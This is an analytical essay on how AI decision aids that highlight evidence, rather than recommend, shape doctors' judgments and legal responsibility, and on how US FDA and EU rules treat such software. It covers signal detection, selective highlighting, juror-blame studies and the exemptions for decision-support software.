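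An average criterion can also hide much of the AI's influence. Douer and Meyer point out that a person with a reliable aid should need less evidence after an alarm and more when there is none. Suppose Doctor A uses a criterion of −0.4 for patients the software flags and +0.4 for the rest, and the software correctly classifies 70% of diseased patients and 70% of healthy ones. The doctor's overall hit rate would be about 83% and the false-alarm rate about 17%, so the average criterion would still be zero. The flag would affect the doctor's threshold for every patient, but a researcher looking at the overall rates would see only a modest rise in discriminability, from 1.68 to 1.88. Calculating the criterion separately for flagged and unflagged patients would show the influence directly.

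Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, because people who knew more about the task had better discriminability but did not differ in criterion. To support this, they would need to show that recommendations shifted the criterion equally in both groups. Their experts were members of the public who knew more about this kind of puzzle, so the result is weak evidence about doctors.

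### Reading a verdict into a highlight

People tend to look for a reason behind a highlight. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), participants saw highlighted words in reviews that an AI had judged to be fake. They often took the highlights both as features of the review and as what the AI had considered in judging it. One participant asked for "a short note next to the highlights saying why they are relevant".

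People's guesses about the AI can be wrong. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) found that people filled gaps in an explanation with plausible assumptions that the explanation didn't support. For example, seven participants saw the smallest change that would have reversed a prediction and assumed that the change involved the features that had mattered most for the original prediction. A doctor could likewise see a highlight, infer a diagnosis that the software had never made, and follow it.

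Even when people can infer the AI's answer, they may not act on it. The crisis-line flags implied a call to the police to anyone who knew the policy, yet people followed the flags less than they followed the recommendations. By contrast, everyone in the house-price experiment chose the wrong price for one house when all the evidence favoured that price.

Researchers could test how much the highlights reveal about the AI's verdict by asking people to guess it. If people who saw the highlights guessed no better than people who saw the same case without them, the highlights would reveal little. If they nearly always guessed correctly, leaving out the verdict would hide little from them, although it might still affect how much weight they gave the verdict.

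### When a doctor may have missed something

A highlight can also persuade a doctor by showing them something they overlooked. *AI Persuasion, Bayesian Attribution, and Career Concerns of Doctors* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of how doctors respond when an AI disagrees with them. In the model, they disagree either because the AI detected an abnormality that the doctor missed or because they weighed the same abnormalities differently.

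A doctor who learns that they missed an important abnormality changes the diagnosis, however skilled they are. If the doctor and the AI disagree about what an abnormality means, a doctor who interprets abnormalities well keeps the original diagnosis. But if the AI gives only a diagnosis, the doctor doesn't know why they disagree and has to weigh both possibilities.

For example, suppose a doctor finds no cancer and the AI diagnoses it. The doctor thinks the chance of cancer is 90% if they missed something and 30% if the AI merely interpreted the same signs differently. If both explanations seem equally likely, the overall chance is 60%:

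0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60%

The doctor therefore changes the diagnosis. If the display had shown that the AI was reacting to a shadow the doctor had already considered, the chance would have been only 30%, and the doctor would have kept the original diagnosis. So a diagnosis shown without its basis can be more persuasive than one shown with it, especially to doctors who know they often miss things.

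In the model, showing doctors what the AI detected changes when they follow it. They would follow it readily when they had missed something, but good diagnosticians would resist it on questions of interpretation. This would explain why radiologists tended to follow AI on lung cancer but disregard it on breast cancer, as Lebovitz and colleagues, cited by Li and colleagues, observed. Diagnosing lung cancer depends mainly on spotting nodules, while breast abnormalities are more varied and harder to interpret.

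A plain box gives the doctor only part of the information that the model assumes. Li and colleagues note that a radiologist who sees several marked spots may still not know how much importance the AI gave to each. Their main model also assumes that neither the doctor nor the AI ever sees an abnormality that isn't there. If some marks are false, a newly noticed spot is much weaker evidence of a mistake. The researchers relax this assumption in an appendix and find that a diagnosis alone can still be more persuasive, but they don't test any of their predictions on doctors.

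### Steering by selection

Whoever decides what software highlights can influence a decision without showing anything false. Suppose a doctor thinks an operation has a 50% chance of helping a patient. The record contains ten independent facts, five of which double the odds and five of which halve them. These cancel out, so a doctor who read all ten would still put the chance at 50%.

If the software has room for three facts, it can show three that favour the operation. The odds in favour then rise from 1:1 to 8:1, and a doctor who considers only those facts puts the chance at 89%. With three facts against the operation, the same doctor would put it at 11%. A doctor who knew how the software chose the facts could correct for this.

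A hospital that profits from operations might deliberately choose a rule that highlights reasons to operate, but software can also steer doctors without anyone intending it. If it highlights the facts behind its prediction, it will tend to show facts that support that prediction. Campagner and colleagues reserve "persuasion" for deliberate attempts to change someone's mind and use "influence" for the broader effect. The distinction matters when assigning blame, but the doctor sees the same facts in either case.

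A safeguard should prevent the choice of facts from favouring an answer that the doctor can't see or question. It shouldn't try to remove all influence, since a display that never changes anyone's mind is useless. Designers could choose facts by a published rule that doesn't depend on the AI's answer, such as marking every laboratory result outside a set range. That would lose much of the benefit of choosing highlights for each patient, and a fixed rule can still favour one answer if its author chooses the range badly.

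Another option is to give equal space to the best evidence for each plausible diagnosis and keep the full record easy to open. But equal space can make a weak case look as good as a strong one. The full record helps only if doctors have time to use it, and a note that the software selected the facts may not be enough to make them check it.

An experiment would give the best evidence that a safeguard works. Researchers could show different doctors the same cases with the same number of accurate highlights, but randomly assign which diagnosis the highlights favour. If the doctors' decisions followed the favoured diagnosis, the choice of highlights would still be influencing them. A good safeguard would reduce that effect and still leave doctors more accurate than they are without AI.

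### Who makes the decision?

Leaving out the recommendation is supposed to keep the decision in the doctor's hands. Douer and Meyer offer a way to measure how much a person contributes to a decision:

responsibility = uncertainty about the person's decision once the system's output is known ÷ uncertainty about it beforehand

The responsibility measure uses entropy to quantify uncertainty. For a yes-or-no decision, entropy is highest when both answers are equally likely. Suppose a doctor and an AI each say yes half the time. If they always agree, the AI's answer completely reveals the doctor's decision, and the doctor's responsibility is 0. If their answers are unrelated, the doctor's responsibility is 1. If they agree 90% of the time, it is about 0.47.

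In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), Douer and Meyer describe broad policies of keeping humans in the loop as misleading, because a person can have formal authority over a decision but contribute very little to it. In their later laboratory experiments, the model's predictions correlated strongly with people's measured contributions and with people's own ratings of those contributions. The main exception was that people who were bad at the task relied too little on a much better system and so took on more responsibility than was ideal.

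Like simple agreement, the formula makes a doctor who would have made all the same decisions without AI look as if they contributed little. It is also hard to apply to highlighting. If the highlighted facts leave only one sensible diagnosis, the doctor's decision is predictable from the display even if the doctor reasoned it through.

*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that a person's formal authority over a decision is enough to keep the AI from influencing it. The person can remain responsible for the final decision while the system changes what they notice, how confident they feel and who seems accountable. Designs that highlight information are open to this objection because their whole purpose is to direct attention.

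*The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) takes the opposite view, that AI creates no "responsibility gap". On this account, AI is a complex technology without agency, so it can't take over any moral responsibility. Designers are responsible for how it works, and the treating physician is responsible for acting on its output. Doctors have always had to decide with the information available to them, and people judge them on that basis.

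These positions are more compatible than they seem. A doctor can be answerable for a decision that software heavily influenced, just as they are for acting on a colleague's misleading summary. But if doctors should be judged on the information available to them, whoever decides what they see must share responsibility for the result, especially when the doctor had 30 seconds and saw three of ten relevant facts. A doctor who had plenty of time and the whole record has less of an excuse.

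Doctors may also follow a highlight because they fear blame for ignoring it. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an "AI penalty" for radiologists who miss an abnormality that an AI detected. In the study, more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in hypothetical cases, including one about a missed brain bleed. Lead author Michael Bernstein says in Medicine@Brown (2025) that such a miss could be worse for a radiologist than one made without AI.

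How a doctor uses the flag can also affect how much jurors blame them. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports a study in which an AI flagged a brain scan as abnormal but the radiologist missed the bleed. 75% of mock jurors blamed the radiologist who had reviewed the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had reviewed it twice. Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) notes that the study didn't examine why. Telling jurors how often the AI is wrong can also reduce blame. When both the AI and the radiologist missed a bleed, half of the jurors in the Brown study sided with the patient, but only a third did after learning how often the AI's negative results were wrong.

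Recommendations create similar pressure. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked 2,808 people to judge a doctor whose patient had come to harm. When the AI had recommended standard care, American laypeople rated accepting the advice 5.45 out of 7 for reasonableness and rejecting it 4.74. German physicians rated the same choices 6.03 and 5.31. When the AI had recommended non-standard care, participants rated accepting and rejecting the advice similarly.

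That experiment did not test how people judge a doctor who ignores a highlight. But the AI in the brain-scan case had only flagged the scan as abnormal, and most mock jurors still blamed the radiologist for missing the bleed. A radiologist who expects such blame may report a doubtful shadow to be safe. Their final answer would then match the flag even though it hadn't convinced them, and none of the measures based on answers alone would show the difference.

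## How do regulators treat software that highlights but does not recommend?

In the United States, a company that sells software for marking suspicious areas on X-rays needs clearance from the FDA, even if the software never names a diagnosis. Software that picks out facts from a patient's written record may not need clearance. European law gives less weight to the difference between highlighting and recommending, and covers most software that informs a medical decision.

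### Four kinds of imaging software

US federal regulations (eCFR) define four kinds of software that help clinicians find, assess or prioritise abnormalities on radiology images.

| Kind | What the software does | Main evidence the manufacturer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Marks areas that may be abnormal, without recommending a diagnosis or prioritising cases | Readers perform better with it |
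| Diagnosis | Characterises lesions that may be cancer | Readers perform better with it |
| Detection and diagnosis | Finds, locates and characterises fractures, lesions or other signs of disease | Readers like the intended users perform better with it, and it locates findings accurately |
| Triage | Tells clinicians that an urgent image is waiting, without marking any location | It prioritises effectively, for example by getting urgent images reviewed sooner |

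In the example of the 71-year-old man's chest X-ray, software that only drew a box around the shadow would count as detection. Adding the 89% suspicion score would probably make it detection and diagnosis. Software that flagged the film for urgent review, without drawing a box, would count as triage.

All four kinds belong to class II, the middle of the three US risk classes for medical devices, so leaving out the diagnosis doesn't put software in a lower class. The FDA kept software for marking mammograms, breast ultrasound scans, lung nodules and tooth decay in class III, the highest class, until its order *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020). Manufacturers now use 510(k) clearance, in which they show that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

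Regulators require evidence about how well people read images, not about whether patients live longer. Manufacturers can use test sets with many more diseased cases than a clinic would see. Early mammography aids did well on selected cases but brought no clear benefit in routine screening. Manufacturers also do not have to test whether their software would work better with or without a verdict, so clearance is little evidence of which display is best.

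In April 2026, the FDA refused a petition from Harrison.ai to exempt some products of all four kinds from 510(k) review. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the agency objected to treating detection and diagnosis software as interchangeable. The two need different tests because detection software has to find abnormalities, whereas diagnosis software may only have to score a spot that the user has already selected.

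The FDA also rejected the argument that radiologists would readily notice if a change made the software less accurate, because they often can't tell a correct mark on a screening mammogram from a false one without a biopsy. Nor did it consider manufacturers' experience a sufficient safeguard. For one type of device, the FDA had first put on hold every application it cleared over several years, each time partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results.

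### The exemption for decision support

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some decision support out of the legal definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. Software has to meet all four of these conditions:

- It doesn't acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as heart traces.
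- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a laboratory result or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or provides recommendations to health professionals about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets those professionals review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

The condition on images applies to the software's input, whatever its output. A program that only draws a box on an image has still analysed it, and the FDA specifically lists locating a suspected nodule as a function that rules out the exemption. Software that reads a radiologist's written findings can qualify because those findings are medical information. The law can therefore be stricter on a plain box than on a list of possible diagnoses drawn from a written report, even though the list comes much closer to a diagnosis.

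Outside imaging, the FDA's examples of exempt software include several programs that highlight information. One flags a low potassium level when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug that is more dangerous when potassium is low. Others summarise a patient's data or match facts in the record to guidelines. These are easy to check because the rule behind each highlight is simple.

Software that learns what to highlight may have more trouble meeting the condition that doctors can review the basis for its output. The FDA describes a program that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram but doesn't adequately disclose which facts it used or which mattered most. The agency counts it as a device, even though it gives the doctor a list rather than a single answer. By the same reasoning, the record-highlighting system that King and colleagues built might have to show physicians why it highlighted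 some tests and not others.

Urgency can also rule out the exemption, because a doctor in a hurry is unlikely to have time to check the software's reasoning. A sepsis alarm is a device even if it proposes no treatment. The trauma display by Mastrianni and colleagues would probably be one too, since it supports decisions clinicians make within a couple of minutes. Software for patients or their families doesn't qualify either, because the exemption covers only support for health professionals.

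### One answer, several options or a risk score

The FDA relaxed its approach in January 2026. It issued new guidance on 6 January and replaced it on 29 January with a version it lists as final. Guidance isn't binding, but manufacturers can use it to judge when the agency is likely to act. The table applies only if the software meets the other conditions for the exemption.

| What the software shows | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
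|---|---|---|
| One recommendation | A device | Still a device, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate |
| A list of options, ranked or unranked | Exempt unless the decision is urgent | Exempt unless the decision is urgent |
| A risk score for a disease | A device | The FDA doesn't intend to enforce the rules for some longer-term scores |

The FDA calls its new approach enforcement discretion. Software covered by it is still legally a device, and the agency can reverse the policy without a change in the law, as Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*.

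In 2022, the FDA justified its stricter treatment of single answers by citing automation bias. It argued that people are more likely to accept software output without considering other information when they see a single answer than when they see a list of options or complete information. The 2026 guidance drops this comparison but still discusses automation bias, now as a reason to ensure professionals have enough time and information to review the software's recommendations.

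The experimental results on the 2022 argument are mixed. Showing people evidence on several options reduced over-reliance in the house-price experiment, but physicians in the sepsis trial did no better with a list of treatments than with one recommendation. A list therefore isn't reliably safer, and the rules give manufacturers a reason to offer a list whether or not it helps doctors.

The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) points out that the FDA doesn't define "clinically appropriate". People can therefore disagree about products such as software that recommends one antibiotic, one of the FDA's examples of enforcement discretion. Doctors often disagree about whether a patient has only one sensible treatment, and a manufacturer has an interest in concluding that there is only one.

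How the FDA treats a risk score depends heavily on how far ahead it predicts. The agency would leave alone a score for future heart trouble based on weight, smoking, blood pressure and a common blood test. It would regulate the same score if it predicted trouble within the next 24 hours, or if it used genetic data whose relevance wasn't established. In another of its examples, the FDA would leave alone software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. The agency gives no general cut-off between 24 hours and 90 days. Gonzalez and Newberger think the FDA has at times been too cautious about low-risk software, but they still worry that poorly validated scores could harm patients.

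### A sliding scale for generative AI

The FDA has also floated an approach that would account more directly for how strongly software steers a decision. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the paper's grid. One axis runs from giving information to acting without a human, and the other measures how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be.

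The paper contrasts a "non-directive" risk score for heart trouble with an instruction to seek emergency care. It also acknowledges that the two may be points on a continuum, according to Arnold & Porter (2026). A continuum fits the evidence on highlighting better than a strict division does.

But the grid doesn't determine whether a product is a device, and Covington notes that the FDA hasn't specified how much evidence each part would require. In *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency stresses that the paper isn't guidance and changes no policy. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the paper had received hundreds of comments by early November.

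### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because the Act lists its purpose, such as hiring staff, marking exams or prioritising emergency calls. It can also be high-risk because it is a product that already needs an outside safety assessment under other EU laws, or a safety component of such a product.

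Article 6(3) exempts some systems with a listed purpose if they pose no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The system must do one of a few limited jobs, such as performing a narrow procedural task or preparing for an assessment that a person will make. Software that sorts incoming documents or makes files searchable could qualify. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people by using personal data to evaluate things like their health, behaviour or performance at work.

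Only some highlighting designs would therefore qualify for the exemption. A program that puts every job application into the same format probably does only preparatory work. One that picks out the passages most likely to predict a good employee is harder to exempt, because it evaluates the applicants and could influence who gets an interview. The "risk of violence" flag in the crisis-line experiment would also be hard to exempt, since its purpose is to influence whom the worker sends.

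Most medical software can't use this exemption, because it applies only to systems that are high-risk because their purpose is listed. Medical devices are usually high-risk because of the product laws. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment falls in class IIa or higher, which requires an outside assessment. The rule refers to "information", so a manufacturer can't avoid it by leaving out the recommendation. The class rises with the harm that a wrong decision could cause, up to class III for death or irreversible damage.

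Article 14 of the Act also requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. The article mentions systems that provide information as well as those that make recommendations. This is sensible because marks and selected evidence can strongly influence people. But awareness alone may not help much, since warnings didn't stop people in the DeepMind fact-checking study from over-relying on the AI's reasoning and judgements. The article doesn't require providers to show that users catch the system's mistakes.

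These duties will apply later than planned because the EU amended the Act through Regulation 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems with a listed purpose (originally 2 August 2026) and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027). The amendments, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms are in force, also clarify the Act's scope, so a company planning a product needs to check the 2024 provisions against the amended text.

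### When a score counts as a decision

European data protection law applies a different test, based on how much someone else relies on the software's output. The leading case is the Court of Justice's SCHUFA ruling of December 2023 (C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that it only supplied scores, while its customers made the decisions.

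EU law generally prohibits fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, with a few exceptions, such as explicit consent. The Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on the score when deciding whether to grant a loan. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused loans to applicants with poor scores. The Court of Justice was concerned that people would otherwise lose protection, because the bank might not know how the score worked and the agency that calculated it could deny having decided anything.

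The ruling concerned credit, and how far it applies to medicine is uncertain. Its reasoning could plausibly apply to a hospital that refused an operation to nearly everyone below a certain score. It would be much less likely to apply to a doctor who considered the score along with an examination and often decided against what the score suggested.

The court set no numerical threshold for strong reliance on a score, and agreement between scores and decisions would alone be weak evidence of such reliance. Who legally makes a decision is also a separate question from who is morally responsible for it.

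### One product under both systems

Suppose a company sells heart clinics software for non-urgent decisions. The first version reads doctors' notes and laboratory results and highlights passages relevant to the patient's treatment. The second adds the patient's risk of heart trouble over the next year. The third also names a drug. Regulators would likely treat each version as follows.

| Version | United States | European Union |
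|---|---|---|
| Highlighted passages | Exempt if doctors can check why the software chose them | A medical device and a high-risk AI system |
| Highlights and a risk score | Probably under enforcement discretion if the inputs are well established | No change in device status, but heavy reliance on the score could make it an automated decision |
| Highlights, a score and one drug | A device, with enforcement discretion only if no other option is clinically appropriate | No change unless a wrong decision could now do more serious harm |

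In the United States, the product's status first changes when the company adds the score. Under the 2022 guidance, that step would have made the product a device subject to the full rules. Now the larger practical change may come when the company adds the drug, if other drugs would also be appropriate. The company could avoid that change by listing all the suitable drugs, even if it ranks them by preference.

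In the EU, a tool that only stores records or retrieves them by a simple search usually isn't a medical device. Software that selects what matters for an individual patient's treatment probably is one, whether or not it also gives a score or recommends a drug.

Under the American exemption, the company might be able to sell the first version without showing the FDA any evidence that it helps doctors. Yet badly chosen highlights can lead doctors to miss something important. The same version would lose the exemption if it analysed heart traces directly instead of reading a cardiologist's report on them, even if it still only highlighted information.
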